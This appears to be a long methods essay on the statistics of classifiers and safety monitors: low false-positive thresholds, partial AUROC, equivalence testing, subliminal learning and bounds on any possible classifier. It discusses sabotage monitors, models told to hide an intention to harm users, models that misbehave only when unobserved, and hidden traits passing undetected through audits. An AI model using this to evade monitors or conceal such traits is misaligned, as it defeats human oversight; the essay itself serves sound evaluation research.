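This check is difficult because the threshold has to be estimated from a sample. *DIME* (2026), a membership attack on image generators, uses a typical measure, the highest true-positive rate at any threshold that flags no more than 1% of the sampled negatives. The chosen threshold stays within that limit on the sample, but its false-positive rate on new outputs is uncertain. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the negatives in the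 sample. The true rate was above 5% in about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did not help.

Tong and colleagues allow fewer false alarms in the sample than the target rate would predict. If a threshold's true false-positive rate equaled the target, the number of false alarms would follow a binomial distribution. They set the limit so that, in this case, that many false alarms or fewer would occur at most 5% of the time. With 10,000 negatives and a target of 0.1%, we would expect ten false alarms, and the rule permits four.

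In a small enough sample, the rule permits none at all, and below a certain size even that isn't enough. The chance of no false alarms is (1 − α)ⁿ, which has to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α):

| False-positive rate to support | Negatives needed with no false alarms |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

For the monitor that needed 95% of its flags to be correct, the same formula gives about 1.1 million honest outputs. A typical test set can therefore show only that false alarms are uncommon, which is not enough to support the claim that an output is "caught with certainty".

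A strict threshold is cautious when deploying a monitor, but it is the wrong choice for showing that the monitor catches almost nothing. If the true false-positive rate is 0.5% instead of the intended 1%, the monitor will catch fewer positives than it would at 1%, and its performance in the tail will look closer to chance than it is. The gap between the intended and actual rates can be large. When *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* tested a monitor on unfamiliar requests with a false-positive budget of 5%, the actual rate was 2.1%.

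To show chance performance, researchers should err towards a lenient threshold. With 10,000 negatives, they can set it at the 121st highest score. Its true false-positive rate will then be at least 1% in 97.5% of studies. Lowering a threshold never reduces the true-positive rate, so an upper bound on the true-positive rate at this threshold also holds at a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. If that bound also has 97.5% confidence, the procedure is wrong at most 5% of the time.

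The upper bound on the true-positive rate is usually a Clopper-Pearson bound, which is computed exactly from the binomial distribution. It is the highest true-positive rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of catching as few positives as observed, or fewer (2.5% for 97.5% confidence). If a monitor catches 10 of 1,000 positives, the 95% upper bound is 1.7%.

The next table shows how many positives researchers need to have roughly an 80% or better chance of establishing a limit at the 5% level, if they know the threshold's false-positive rate exactly.

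| True rate of catching positives | Upper limit to establish | Positives needed | Catches permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 124 | 2 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 12 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 3,200 | 36 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 473 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 10,000 | 12 |

Estimating the threshold raises these numbers. To show that a true rate of 1% is below 2%, researchers need about 1,500 positives if they have 100,000 negatives, and about 2,300 if they have 10,000. Extra negatives therefore help more here than in a test of the AUROC, where ten negatives per positive give most of the benefit.

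A rough check of the tail takes much less data. If the classifier caught three of the 286 positives that are enough for an AUROC test with a margin of 0.05, the upper bound on the share of positives it catches would be 2.7%, which would rule out a hidden group making up 5% of positives. It is even simpler to count the positives that score above every negative. If the scores of 286 positives and 2,995 negatives came from the same distribution, we would expect 0.1 such positives. The monitor with the telltale function call would produce about 14.

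These bounds assume independent outputs, so researchers with several outputs per prompt need to resample whole prompts, as with the AUROC. Coarse scores can also make a judge look worse than it is. If a judge gives its top score to 3% of honest outputs, every threshold flags either none of them or at least 3%. At a false-positive limit of 1%, the judge then catches nothing because of its rating scale, whatever its ability. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* mentions this kind of problem for the older attack, whose scores are based on 128 subsets and are too coarse to use reliably at 0.1%.

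### Partial AUROC

Results at a single false-positive rate can be misleading when many positives have similar scores. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. On Llama-2, a detector caught 11.4% of one family of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. On Mistral, another model, the overall AUROC hardly changed with the choice of reference prompts, but detection of the same family ranged from 0% to 100%, so a test at one threshold might have found nothing by chance.

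The partial AUROC is the area under only part of the curve, for example from a false-positive rate of 0 to β. A perfect classifier has an area of β and a classifier at chance has β²/2. To make this easier to read, researchers usually rescale it with a formula by McClish, which *Restricting datasets to classifiable samples augments discovery of immune disease biomarkers* writes as

rescaled partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (area − β²/2) / (β − β²/2)]

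The rescaled area is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect detection. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) give an example in *pROC*, a guide to their statistical software, where a standard neurological score predicted which of 141 patients with a brain haemorrhage would do badly. Between false-positive rates of 0 and 10%, the score's area was 3.1%, compared with 10% for a perfect test and 0.5% for one at chance, so the rescaled value was 0.637. A bootstrap interval for the area ran from 1.6% to 5.0%, or about 0.56 to 0.74 after rescaling.

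The rescaled value reflects the groups that the full AUROC does not reveal. For the monitor with 5% of positives above every negative and 5% below, it is 0.525 over the range from 0 to 1%, while the full AUROC is 0.5. If a share e of positives score above every negative and the rest look like negatives, it is 0.5 + e/2, the same formula as for the full AUROC. A margin of 0.05 would therefore again allow 10% of positives to be detected with certainty, and excluding 1% requires a margin of 0.005. Small differences on this scale are easy to misjudge. In one of Kravchik Taub and colleagues' experiments, the new attack caught 2.2% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, more than double the chance rate, but its rescaled partial AUROC was only 0.504.

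Showing with 80% power that the value is below 0.505 takes roughly 570 positives and plenty of negatives. The fixed-rate test needs more, 1,000, because it doesn't give extra weight to a positive that scores above every negative, as the area does. But only about six of the 570 positives would fall in the range by chance, so a normal approximation is poor and an ordinary bootstrap can fail. With 100 positives, for example, a classifier at chance has none in the range 37% of the time. Every bootstrap sample then has an area of zero, so the interval has no width. Researchers should simulate a classifier at the edge of the margin to check that it passes the test no more than 5% of the time.

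Researchers should also fix the range of false-positive rates in advance, since the result can depend on it. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of one reader's CT results with and without the patient's clinical history. The two ROC curves differed significantly at a false-positive rate of 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

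### A band around the whole curve

Researchers don't need to choose a false-positive rate or range if they report a simultaneous band, which is a region around the estimated ROC curve that contains the entire true curve in 95% of studies. Readers can then check whichever false-positive rate matters to them.

Checking for outputs caught at very low false-positive rates takes many more positives. The simplest upper confidence band is the same distance above the estimated ROC curve at every false-positive rate. Even if researchers know the distribution of the negatives exactly, that distance is about 1.22/√m for m positives, or 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 positives. A band this wide cannot distinguish a true-positive rate of 1% from one of 4%. Reducing the distance to one percentage point takes about 15,000 positives.

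Other bands adapt their height to the local variance, which is small at false-positive rates near zero, but the theory behind them is weakest there. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) constructs its band only between a small positive false-positive rate and one minus that rate, so the band excludes the lowest rates. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* (2021) provides one-sided bands over a chosen range and sets a floor on the estimated standard deviation to avoid dividing by a near-zero number. Readers should check the lowest false-positive rate a published band covers before relying on it.

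A practical compromise is to test a few false-positive rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and claim chance performance in the tail only if every test passes. Like TOST, this needs no correction for multiple tests, because all of them must pass. By contrast, *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) divides its permitted error among a grid of thresholds, because it uses the strongest sign of a leak at any of them.

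### Bounds from differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data barely changes the output of a computation. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) states what it means for an attacker who tries to detect that person's data:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + η

The number ε limits how many times more often the attacker flags members than non-members, and η is an allowance for cases the attacker can catch with certainty. A second inequality limits the right end of the curve in the same way. Privacy researchers write δ instead of η, but here δ stands for the equivalence margin.

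The inequality is useful for stating a claim about a safety classifier because it applies at every threshold and tightly limits the share of positives caught at very low false-positive rates, where the AUROC constrains it only loosely. With ε = 0.2 and η = 0, a classifier can catch at most 1.22% of positives at a false-positive rate of 1%. Together with the companion inequality, these values also keep the AUROC at or below 0.55. The monitor with the telltale function call violates the inequality for every ε unless η is at least 0.05.

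But verifying the bound takes a lot of data. For a classifier at chance, showing that the true-positive rate is below 1.22% at a false-positive rate of 1% takes about 14,000 positive examples, and this covers only one threshold.

Privacy audits usually compute a bound in the other direction. They run an attack, and a successful attack proves that ε is at least a certain size. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) computes this as

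lower bound on ε = log[(lower bound on TPR − η) / (upper bound on FPR)]

or zero if that is negative, and repeats the calculation for the right end of the curve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) found that Clopper-Pearson is a popular choice for such bounds and that some audits report no interval at all.

An audit result of zero means only that the audit found no leak, just as a nonsignificant test against an AUROC of 0.5 means only that the test found no difference. To show that a classifier is close to chance, researchers have to swap the bounds, using the upper bound for the true-positive rate and the lower bound for the false-positive rate. Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 1,000 positives and 100 of 10,000 negatives at a threshold fixed beforehand. Both rates are exactly 1%, and the audit's lower bound on ε is zero. With η = 0 and 95% confidence,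 swapping the bounds gives an upper bound on ε of 0.81, so the monitor might still flag positives up to 2.2 times as often as negatives. This upper bound applies only to this monitor at this threshold. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that any one attack can only give a lower bound on the true ε, since a better attack might reveal more.

### When the tail matters and when the average does

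Performance at very low false-positive rates matters most when false alarms are especially harmful or one confident detection is enough to act on. A human reviewer who can read 50 outputs a day cares only about the highest scores, and so does an investigator who would need just one proven case of sabotage to justify withdrawing a model. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate when false alarms are especially harmful, the share of negatives correctly cleared at a low miss rate when misses are, and balanced accuracy when the two errors are about equally harmful.

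The right end of the ROC curve matters for claims that a model can't tell a test from real use. If test transcripts are the positives, a model that misbehaves only when it is almost certain it is not being tested must recognise some real transcripts, and these must score below nearly every test transcript. Researchers can check for this by swapping the classes and running the same tests. Carlini and colleagues' example of an attack that identified non-members perfectly shows that the two ends of the curve can differ completely.

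Pooling adds up weak signals, as *Excess Separability* (2026) describes for training data, so only the average seems to matter. A margin on the AUROC protects against someone who adds up scores, but not against someone who looks for a single extreme score. If 5% of sabotaged outputs score above every honest one, a source that sabotages every output will produce at least one such score in 100 independent outputs 99.4% of the time, even if the AUROC per output is exactly 0.5.

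When a developer repeatedly keeps the better-scoring of two answers, a trait with an AUROC of 0.5 doesn't become more common. But the top scores matter far more when the developer keeps the best of 16. If 5% of the answers with a rare trait score above every answer without it, 5% score below all of those, and the rest score like answers without it, an answer with the trait wins with probability 0.05 + 0.90/16, or 0.106, instead of 1/16, so the trait's odds grow by 70% per round.

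The average is the right measure when the question is about typical outputs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) studies how language models represent different kinds of lie. It uses the AUROC as its main measure because its aim is to measure how well the internal states separate overall. It acknowledges that a deployed lie detector would need a strict limit on false alarms.

If a classifier catches a small group of outputs, researchers should read them and check whether it catches the same ones after retraining. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), researchers trained 128 models on random halves of about 17 million examples and found that whether an attack detected a particular training example varied greatly from one model to another. A monitor that catches the same 5% of sabotage after every retraining has probably found a recognisable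 technique, and it misses the other 95% every time. If it catches a different 5% each time, a developer could catch considerably more by running several versions, although each version would add false alarms.

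## Why one classifier's failure does not show that two kinds of output are alike

One classifier can perform at chance, both on average and at low false-positive rates, while another easily separates the same outputs. The usual reason is that the classifiers differ in *capacity*, meaning the patterns they can represent and the patterns they can learn from their labelled data.

### Patterns a classifier cannot represent

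Suppose a coding agent runs tests and then writes a summary, which is deceptive if it contradicts the test log. Let x₁ be 1 if the log shows a pass and −1 if it shows a failure, and let x₂ be 1 if the summary claims a pass and −1 if it claims a failure. All four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common.

| Test log | Summary claims | Class | x₂ − x₁ | −x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | honest | 0 | −1 |
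| fail | fail | honest | 0 | −1 |
| fail | pass | deceptive | 2 | 1 |
| pass | fail | deceptive | −2 | 1 |

A linear classifier gives each output the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For any weights, the two honest outputs get opposite scores, and so do the two deceptive ones. For every pair in which the deceptive output scores higher than the honest one, there is a matching pair in which it scores lower by the same amount, so every linear classifier has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The score −x₁x₂, which only requires multiplying the two features, has an AUROC of 1.

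False claims of success make up half of the deceptive outputs, and the linear score x₂ − x₁ would still catch all of them with no false alarms. But a logistic regression trained on enough of this data would have weights close to zero, so researchers who relied on training would probably never find that score.

### Patterns a classifier cannot learn from its data

A classifier that can represent a pattern may still lack the data to find it. Suppose researchers describe each output by 1,000 yes-or-no features, and the only real signal is one pair of features whose agreement or disagreement predicts the class 55% of the time. The classifier would have to find that pair among 499,500. With 286 labelled outputs, about 23,000 useless pairs would match the labels at least 55% of the time by luck, and the best of them would reach about 64%, so the real pair would not stand out. With 5,000 labelled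 outputs, the best useless pair would reach only about 53%, and the real one would usually rank first.

A chance result therefore applies to one kind of classifier trained on a certain amount of data.

### Removing every linear signal

*Linear concept erasure* edits a model's internal activations so that linear classifiers can no longer predict a concept from them. The best-known method is LEACE (Belrose and colleagues, 2023). For two classes, it makes the smallest change, in squared distance, that gives both the same average activation, and it does this by removing the information along a single direction.

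If two classes have the same average activations, logistic regression and similar linear methods cannot achieve a lower average loss than ignoring the activations and predicting the base rate. These methods minimise a convex loss, meaning a penalty whose graph curves upwards. For such a loss, the average penalty over a class is at least the penalty at the class's average score. Equal average activations give both classes the same average score whatever the weights, so giving every example that score never increases the average loss.

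This guarantee applies to the loss, not the AUROC. Suppose that along some direction every negative has the value 0, while 90% of positives have the value 1 and the other 10% have −9. Both classes average 0, so a logistic regression can't lower its loss by using this direction. Yet the raw value ranks a random positive above a random negative 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9.

A nonlinear classifier can separate two classes that have the same average if they differ in some other way. Suppose both classes are normally distributed around the same average, but the positives have 1.5 times the standard deviation. Squared distance from the average along one direction then separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.63. Summing this distance over 20 such independent directions raises the AUROC to 0.96. When a linear probe fails on erased activations, we therefore learn only that the erasure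 worked as designed.

### Subliminal learning and the 0.53 probe

Research on subliminal learning contains a case of the same mistake. Cloud and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that a student can pick up a teacher's favourite animal from number sequences, and they also searched those sequences for visible traces of the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* describes the main checks, in which other language models judged the data and models tried to identify the animal from hundreds or thousands of examples in their prompts. Neither check revealed the trait. But shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the signal, which suggests that much of it lies in their order. A classifier that only counts how often each number appears would miss that part.

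Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They had each teacher generate 30,000 completions, then filtered each set and cut it to 10,000 for training. The numbers were far from uniformly distributed, with peaks at consecutive digits such as 123 and 678, but the peaks were almost the same for a teacher with a preference for pandas and for a control. A logistic regression trained to tell trait sequences from control sequences had an AUROC of 0.53, and the paper concludes that the two distributions are "not meaningfully separable".

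The students' behaviour contradicts the claim that the two kinds of output are alike. The reproduction confirmed the original effect in Qwen2.5-7B across ten animals, and the change was even larger for some politicians. A Qwen student trained on control numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while one trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%. But a third model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

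Depending on test set size, an AUROC of 0.53 can be inconclusive, significantly different from chance, or both significantly different from chance and equivalent to it. The table uses the variance formula for identical distributions and a margin of 0.05.

| Test sequences per class | 90% interval | p, ordinary test | Inside 0.45 to 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.500 to 0.560 | 0.10 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.509 to 0.551 | 0.02 | No |
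| 2,000 | 0.515 to 0.545 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.523 to 0.537 | below 0.000001 | Yes |

With 2,000 sequences per class, researchers could correctly report that the probe is equivalent to chance at classifying single sequences. But a student trains on thousands of sequences from one teacher. By the pooling formula, a per-sequence AUROC of 0.53 rises to 0.77 over 100 independent sequences and 0.99 over 1,000, so an equivalence margin of 0.05 is much too wide for data that a model will train on in bulk.

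Training accumulates weak signals in a similar way. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activity in one direction, and the student gradually learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

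The training gradients, which determine how each example changes the student, have a small but consistent component along that direction. Over 10,000 examples, a consistent component grows 10,000-fold, while random ones partly cancel and grow only about 100-fold. The choice of optimiser also matters. Plain gradient descent failed to transfer the direction because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated the updates, but an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates succeeded.

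The student may not be using the signal that the logistic regression found. Some of the signal lies in single numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how each trait changes the probability of every number from 00 to 99. Traits that changed the probabilities in similar ways tended to transfer to each other, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.63 in ordinary fine-tuning on numbers. These correlations are moderate, so other signals may depend on the order or combination of numbers.

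### Stronger classifiers on the same kind of data

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) used a classifier that needs no training. It uses a base model, which has learned to predict text but is not yet an assistant, to measure how probable a response is after each of two introductions. For instance, one introduction describes an assistant that loves owls and the other describes an assistant that loves trains. The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the scores of several responses can be added.

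With number sequences from Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, this score separated owl-lovers from train-lovers with an AUROC of 0.62 on one sequence and 0.96 on 30, close to the 0.95 that the pooling formula predicts for 30. When asked directly which system prompt had produced the sequences, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.68 over 30 sequences, and Olmo 3 itself scored 0.61.

The gap was wider when the model was given a hidden intention. Amram told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to cause harm, then removed any answers that looked suspicious. Across 30 answers, the base model separated the remaining ones from ordinary answers with an AUROC of 0.94, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the generating model 0.36. Someone who tested only GPT-4.1 could have reported that the two kinds of answers looked alike.

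The comparison closest to the reproduction's probe is between owl-lovers and a model with no special prompt. The base model scored only 0.70 on it over 30 sequences, which the pooling formula converts to about 0.54 per sequence, hardly better than the logistic regression. But the two prompted assistants scored 0.02 and 0.21, so they very consistently ranked the sequences in the wrong order. Reversing the first one's scores would give 0.98. Amram left the scores as they were because reversing them requires labelled examples, which an auditor may not have. Researchers testing whether two kinds of output are alike do have them, and should read 0.02 as clear evidence of a difference.

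No classifier was best in every case. When the secret intention was either to harm or to befriend the user, the base model distinguished the two intentions with an AUROC of 0.88 on 30 written answers but only 0.52 on 30 number sequences.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) give more direct evidence that the numbers differ. They used an instruction-tuned model from the same Qwen family as the reproduction and measured how well it predicted unseen sequences from animal-loving teachers. Its average loss was 0.410 with the teacher's true system prompt and 0.516 with its default prompt (lower is better). Apart from the effects of filtering, the two losses would be equal if both prompts produced the same distribution of sequences.

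Hu and colleagues then searched for the prompt that best explains a dataset. Their method trains a block of 128 artificial tokens in place of the system prompt, asks the model to put that block into words, and keeps the wording that best predicts the data. This method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while a search in which a language model read the data and proposed prompts identified it in none.

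Their method also worked on data that failed to change the student. Two Llama models showed almost no subliminal learning under the standard recipe, yet the search usually recovered the animal from their numbers, and a different way of training the students then produced the effect. The students in Amram's study named owls as their favourite animal at most 2% of the time, although a classifier could separate the data they had learned from. Training a student, like running a classifier, can therefore miss a real difference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* also reports that the student inherits the trait only sometimes.

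### A fixed ladder of classifiers

Researchers can test whether a chance-level result depends on the classifier by running increasingly capable classifiers on the same outputs. They should choose the classifiers, their tuning budgets and the amount of training data before seeing any results.

| Classifier | What it can find | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on length, format and word or number counts | Features more common in one class | Order and combinations |
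| Decision trees on the same features and on adjacent pairs | Combinations of a few features | Patterns spread over a whole output |
| Prompted language model | Differences in meaning or tone | Statistical patterns with no obvious meaning |
| Linear and nonlinear probes on activations | Differences a model represents while reading | Signals that this model does not represent |
| Fine-tuned language model | Most of the above | Patterns too weak for its training data |

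Researchers then run an equivalence test on each classifier and report equivalence for the whole ladder only if every one passes. This takes more data than a single test. If five classifiers are truly at chance, the margin is 0.05 and negatives are plentiful, about 456 positives are enough for at least an 80% chance that all five pass, compared with 286 for one classifier.

Each classifier also needs a positive control containing the kind of pattern it is meant to detect. For the decision trees, researchers could plant a mismatch between two features, as in the test log example. A control that differs only in length would not show that the trees can detect combinations of features.

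The ladder must also cover the places where a signal might be. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) excluded a commercial name from everything a student model was trained to predict. The student's average probability of producing such a name still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40, because related words had carried the preference. A scan for unusually likely words can detect this kind of transfer. When the trait was a habit of agreeing with users, it passed through the network's internal computation, and four audits missed it in two model families. Madl warns that an audit used on the wrong kind of signal "can give false assurance".

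### Learning curves

A *learning curve* shows how the test AUROC of one kind of classifier changes as its training set grows. If the classifier has found nothing, the curve helps to tell whether it had too little data or there was nothing it could find.

A simple model shows how slowly the curve can rise. Suppose the activations have d = 4,096 independent dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and the class averages are a distance D apart. A linear probe estimates the direction between the averages from n outputs per class. The error in that estimate has a total variance of about 2d/n, so

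AUROC ≈ Φ(D² / √(2(D² + 2d/n)))

If the best linear probe would have an AUROC of 0.70, D is 0.74, and the formula gives:

| Training outputs per class | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.69 |

With 100 training outputs per class, this probe could easily pass an equivalence test at a margin of 0.05, however large the test set.

If the learning curve is still rising at the largest training size, researchers should limit their claim to probes trained on that much data, or collect more data. A flat curve is only weak evidence that more data would not help. Going from 100 to 300 training outputs would raise the AUROC here by only about 0.01, which is less than the standard error of a test with 286 positives. A classifier that depends on a combination of features can also stay near 0.5 until it has enough data to learn the right combination,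 then improve quickly.

The training set should be at least as large as the one the people or models in question will have. A student in the reproduction learned from 10,000 sequences, so a probe trained on 500 would be a poor guide to what the student could learn. Stronger assumptions about the signal can replace some of the data. For example, Amram's base-model score requires a good guess about the hidden prompt instead of labelled training data.

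### Access to internal activations

A model's activations can reveal information that its answers don't express, as linear probes showed in Ferrara's introspection study. The evidence on training data is mixed. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of training by averaging a model's activations over the training set and adding the result to its activations while it answered questions. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing in the data. But the method predicted that the model's preference for pandas would rise from 13.4% to 25.8%, and after training it was 30.0%.

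Other predictions were much worse. The method predicted a preference of 22.0% for Ronald Reagan, but the real figure was 98.4%. For New York City, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the preference fell to 3.4%. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the added activity and reported the best result, so the successful predictions look better than an auditor could expect without knowing the answer.

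*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* compared average activations on 512 trait sequences and 512 control sequences and found no sign of the teacher's favorite animal. The animal was detectable in gradients when a steering vector had given the teacher the trait, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama, but not when a system prompt had. Both analyses relied on averages, so neither rules out a nonlinear difference in the activations.

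Researchers can also examine weight changes. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* fine-tunes one model separately on several datasets from the same teacher, then looks for a weight change that is consistent across the datasets while the task-specific changes vary. This method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for. But it always returns some direction, so researchers still have to amplify that direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

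### When a classifier separates the classes by an artefact

Stronger classifiers carry the opposite risk of separating the classes by a feature unrelated to the behaviour of interest, such as length, formatting or collection date. If sabotaged outputs are on average half a standard deviation longer than honest ones, and both sets of lengths are normally distributed with equal spread, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.64.

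In Amram's data, owl-loving answers used the word "I" 56% of the time, against 4% for answers written with no special prompt. Flagging that word would give an AUROC of 0.76 without any information about owls. Amram also tried an introduction that said only that the assistant had a hidden intention. It separated the secretly harmful answers from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but mostly by detecting that the model had received some system prompt. It also separated the owl-loving answers from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 1.00, although their prompt contained no hidden intention.

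Whether an artefact matters depends on the claim. If a developer claims that a monitor detects sabotage, a length artefact undermines the claim, because the monitor may fail once sabotaged and honest outputs have the same length. An artefact also undermines the claim that number sequences reveal a particular trait. To support that claim, researchers would need controls from a teacher with a different trait and a similar prompt, as in Amram's comparison of owls and trains.

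For a claim that a model cannot distinguish a test from real use, any difference the model can detect matters, even one as trivial as an odd date format. The launch order that exposed Singh's sham robot episodes was also an artefact, and removing it was right because an attacker could have used it. Differences that never reach the model, such as those in file names, don't matter for this claim, and researchers should remove them before training any classifier.

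To find out how much an artefact contributes to a classifier's performance, researchers can train a classifier on the suspected feature alone, then measure the full classifier's AUROC among outputs that match on that feature. Qi and colleagues did something similar when they paired inserted bugs with historical bugs of about the same size. But if an agent needs extra code to hide its sabotage, length is part of the signal, and chance performance on length-matched outputs shows only that the classifier finds nothing beyond length.

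## What can be said about every possible classifier

No matter how many classifiers researchers test, a stronger one may exist. Probability theory defines the strongest possible classifier for any two classes of output. Researchers can rarely compute its scores, but they can use its definition to work out which claims about all classifiers they can support.

### The best-possible classifier

Let p(x) be the probability that a random positive is the output x, and q(x) the probability that a random negative is x. The best possible classifier scores each output by the likelihood ratio, p(x)/q(x).

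No classifier has a higher AUROC than the ratio p/q, which can be shown with a guessing game. A player sees one random positive and one random negative, in random order, and has to pick the positive. A classifier's AUROC is the probability of winning by picking the output with the higher score and tossing a coin for ties. If the two outputs are a and b, the odds that a is the positive are p(a)q(b) to p(b)q(a), so a is the better guess whenever p(a)/q(a) is larger than p(b)/q(b). Picking the output with the higher ratio is therefore the best guess for every pair, so no other rule can win more often overall.

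Suppose there are only three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability among positives | Probability among negatives | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

The positive has the higher ratio in 38% of pairs and the same ratio in 36%, so the best possible AUROC is 0.38 + 0.36/2 = 0.56. A classifier that ranked C first, then A, then B would have an AUROC of 0.46, or 0.54 with its scores reversed.

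### Why testing a classifier gives only a lower bound

Testing a classifier gives a lower bound on how separable the classes are, never an upper bound. If a classifier has an AUROC of 0.60, the best-possible AUROC is at least 0.60. An AUROC of 0.50 adds no information about the best-possible AUROC, which is at least 0.50 for any two classes. A classifier can therefore pass an equivalence test with a very tight margin even when the best-possible AUROC is 1.

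Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, built a formal test on this argument. They wanted to check models that predict the probability of each of several labels. For each example, they draw an artificial label from the model's predicted probabilities. They then train a second classifier, the distinguisher, to tell examples with real labels from examples with artificial ones, and measure its AUROC on held-out data. If the predictions were exactly right, even the best-possible distinguisher would perform at chance. With A for the distinguisher's estimated AUROC, a 95% lower confidence bound on the best-possible AUROC is

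lower bound = A − 1.645 × SE

or 0.5 if that is higher. An estimate of 0.56 with a standard error of 0.015 gives a lower bound of 0.535. Researchers who try several classifiers can report the highest of the lower bounds if they correct for multiple tests, for example by computing each of five bounds at 99% confidence.

A lower bound near 0.5 can come from a weak distinguisher or a small test set as well as from a good model, so Chen and Lei go too far when they write that a smaller lower bound implies a better model. They note themselves that a better distinguisher gives the test more power. The probe in the earlier example, with an estimate of 0.52 and a standard error of 0.015, gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is compatible with the best possible classifier having any AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

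### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance*, or TV, between two classes is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outputs. It runs from 0 for identical classes to 1 for classes that never produce the same output. In the example with three outputs, the set containing only A has the largest difference, 0.5 versus 0.4, so the TV is 0.1.

A classifier can flag any set of outputs, so the total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate that any classifier can achieve. TV therefore gives both an upper and a lower bound on the best possible AUROC.

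The rule with the largest gap gives the lower limit. Used as a yes-or-no classifier, it has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the gap, so the best possible AUROC is at least 0.5 + TV/2.

For the upper limit, *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the fact that no attack's true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than TV. The ROC curve therefore stays on or below a line that starts at a height of TV and runs parallel to the diagonal until it reaches 1. The area under that line is the whole unit square minus a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, which is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Expanding this and combining the two limits gives

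0.5 + TV/2 ≤ best-possible AUROC ≤ 0.5 + TV − TV²/2

The AUROC equals its lower limit when a single yes-or-no feature carries all the information. It equals its upper limit when a fraction TV of the positives resemble no negative, the same fraction of the negatives resemble no positive, and the remaining positives and negatives can't be told apart.

| TV per output | Best-possible AUROC | Most positives any classifier can catch at a 1% false-positive rate | Highest possible TV after pooling 100 outputs |
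|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5005 to 0.5010 | 1.1% | 0.095 |
| 0.02 | 0.510 to 0.520 | 3% | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 to 0.595 | 11% | over 0.999 |

The last column gives the maximum for k independent outputs, 1 − (1 − TV)ᵏ. A source reaches this maximum when a share TV of its outputs are unmistakable and the rest look ordinary, because a single unmistakable output then identifies the source.

An upper bound on TV is therefore much more useful than an equivalence result for one classifier, because it covers every classifier, every threshold and any amount of pooling. It also covers anything computed from the outputs, including a model trained on them, since applying the same computation to both classes can never increase their TV. A TV of about 0.00001 per output is always low enough to keep the TV between two training sets of 10,000 independent outputs below 0.1.

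To guarantee that no classifier has an AUROC above 0.55, researchers need to show that TV is at most 0.051. If they know only that the best possible AUROC is at most 0.55, TV could be as high as 0.1.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the upper limit on AUROC as if it were the best detector's actual AUROC, and uses it to calculate how many text samples a detector needs. By that formula, a TV of 0.55 is enough for an AUROC of 0.90. But in the least favourable case, the best detector reaches only 0.78 at that TV, and guaranteeing 0.90 requires a TV of 0.80.

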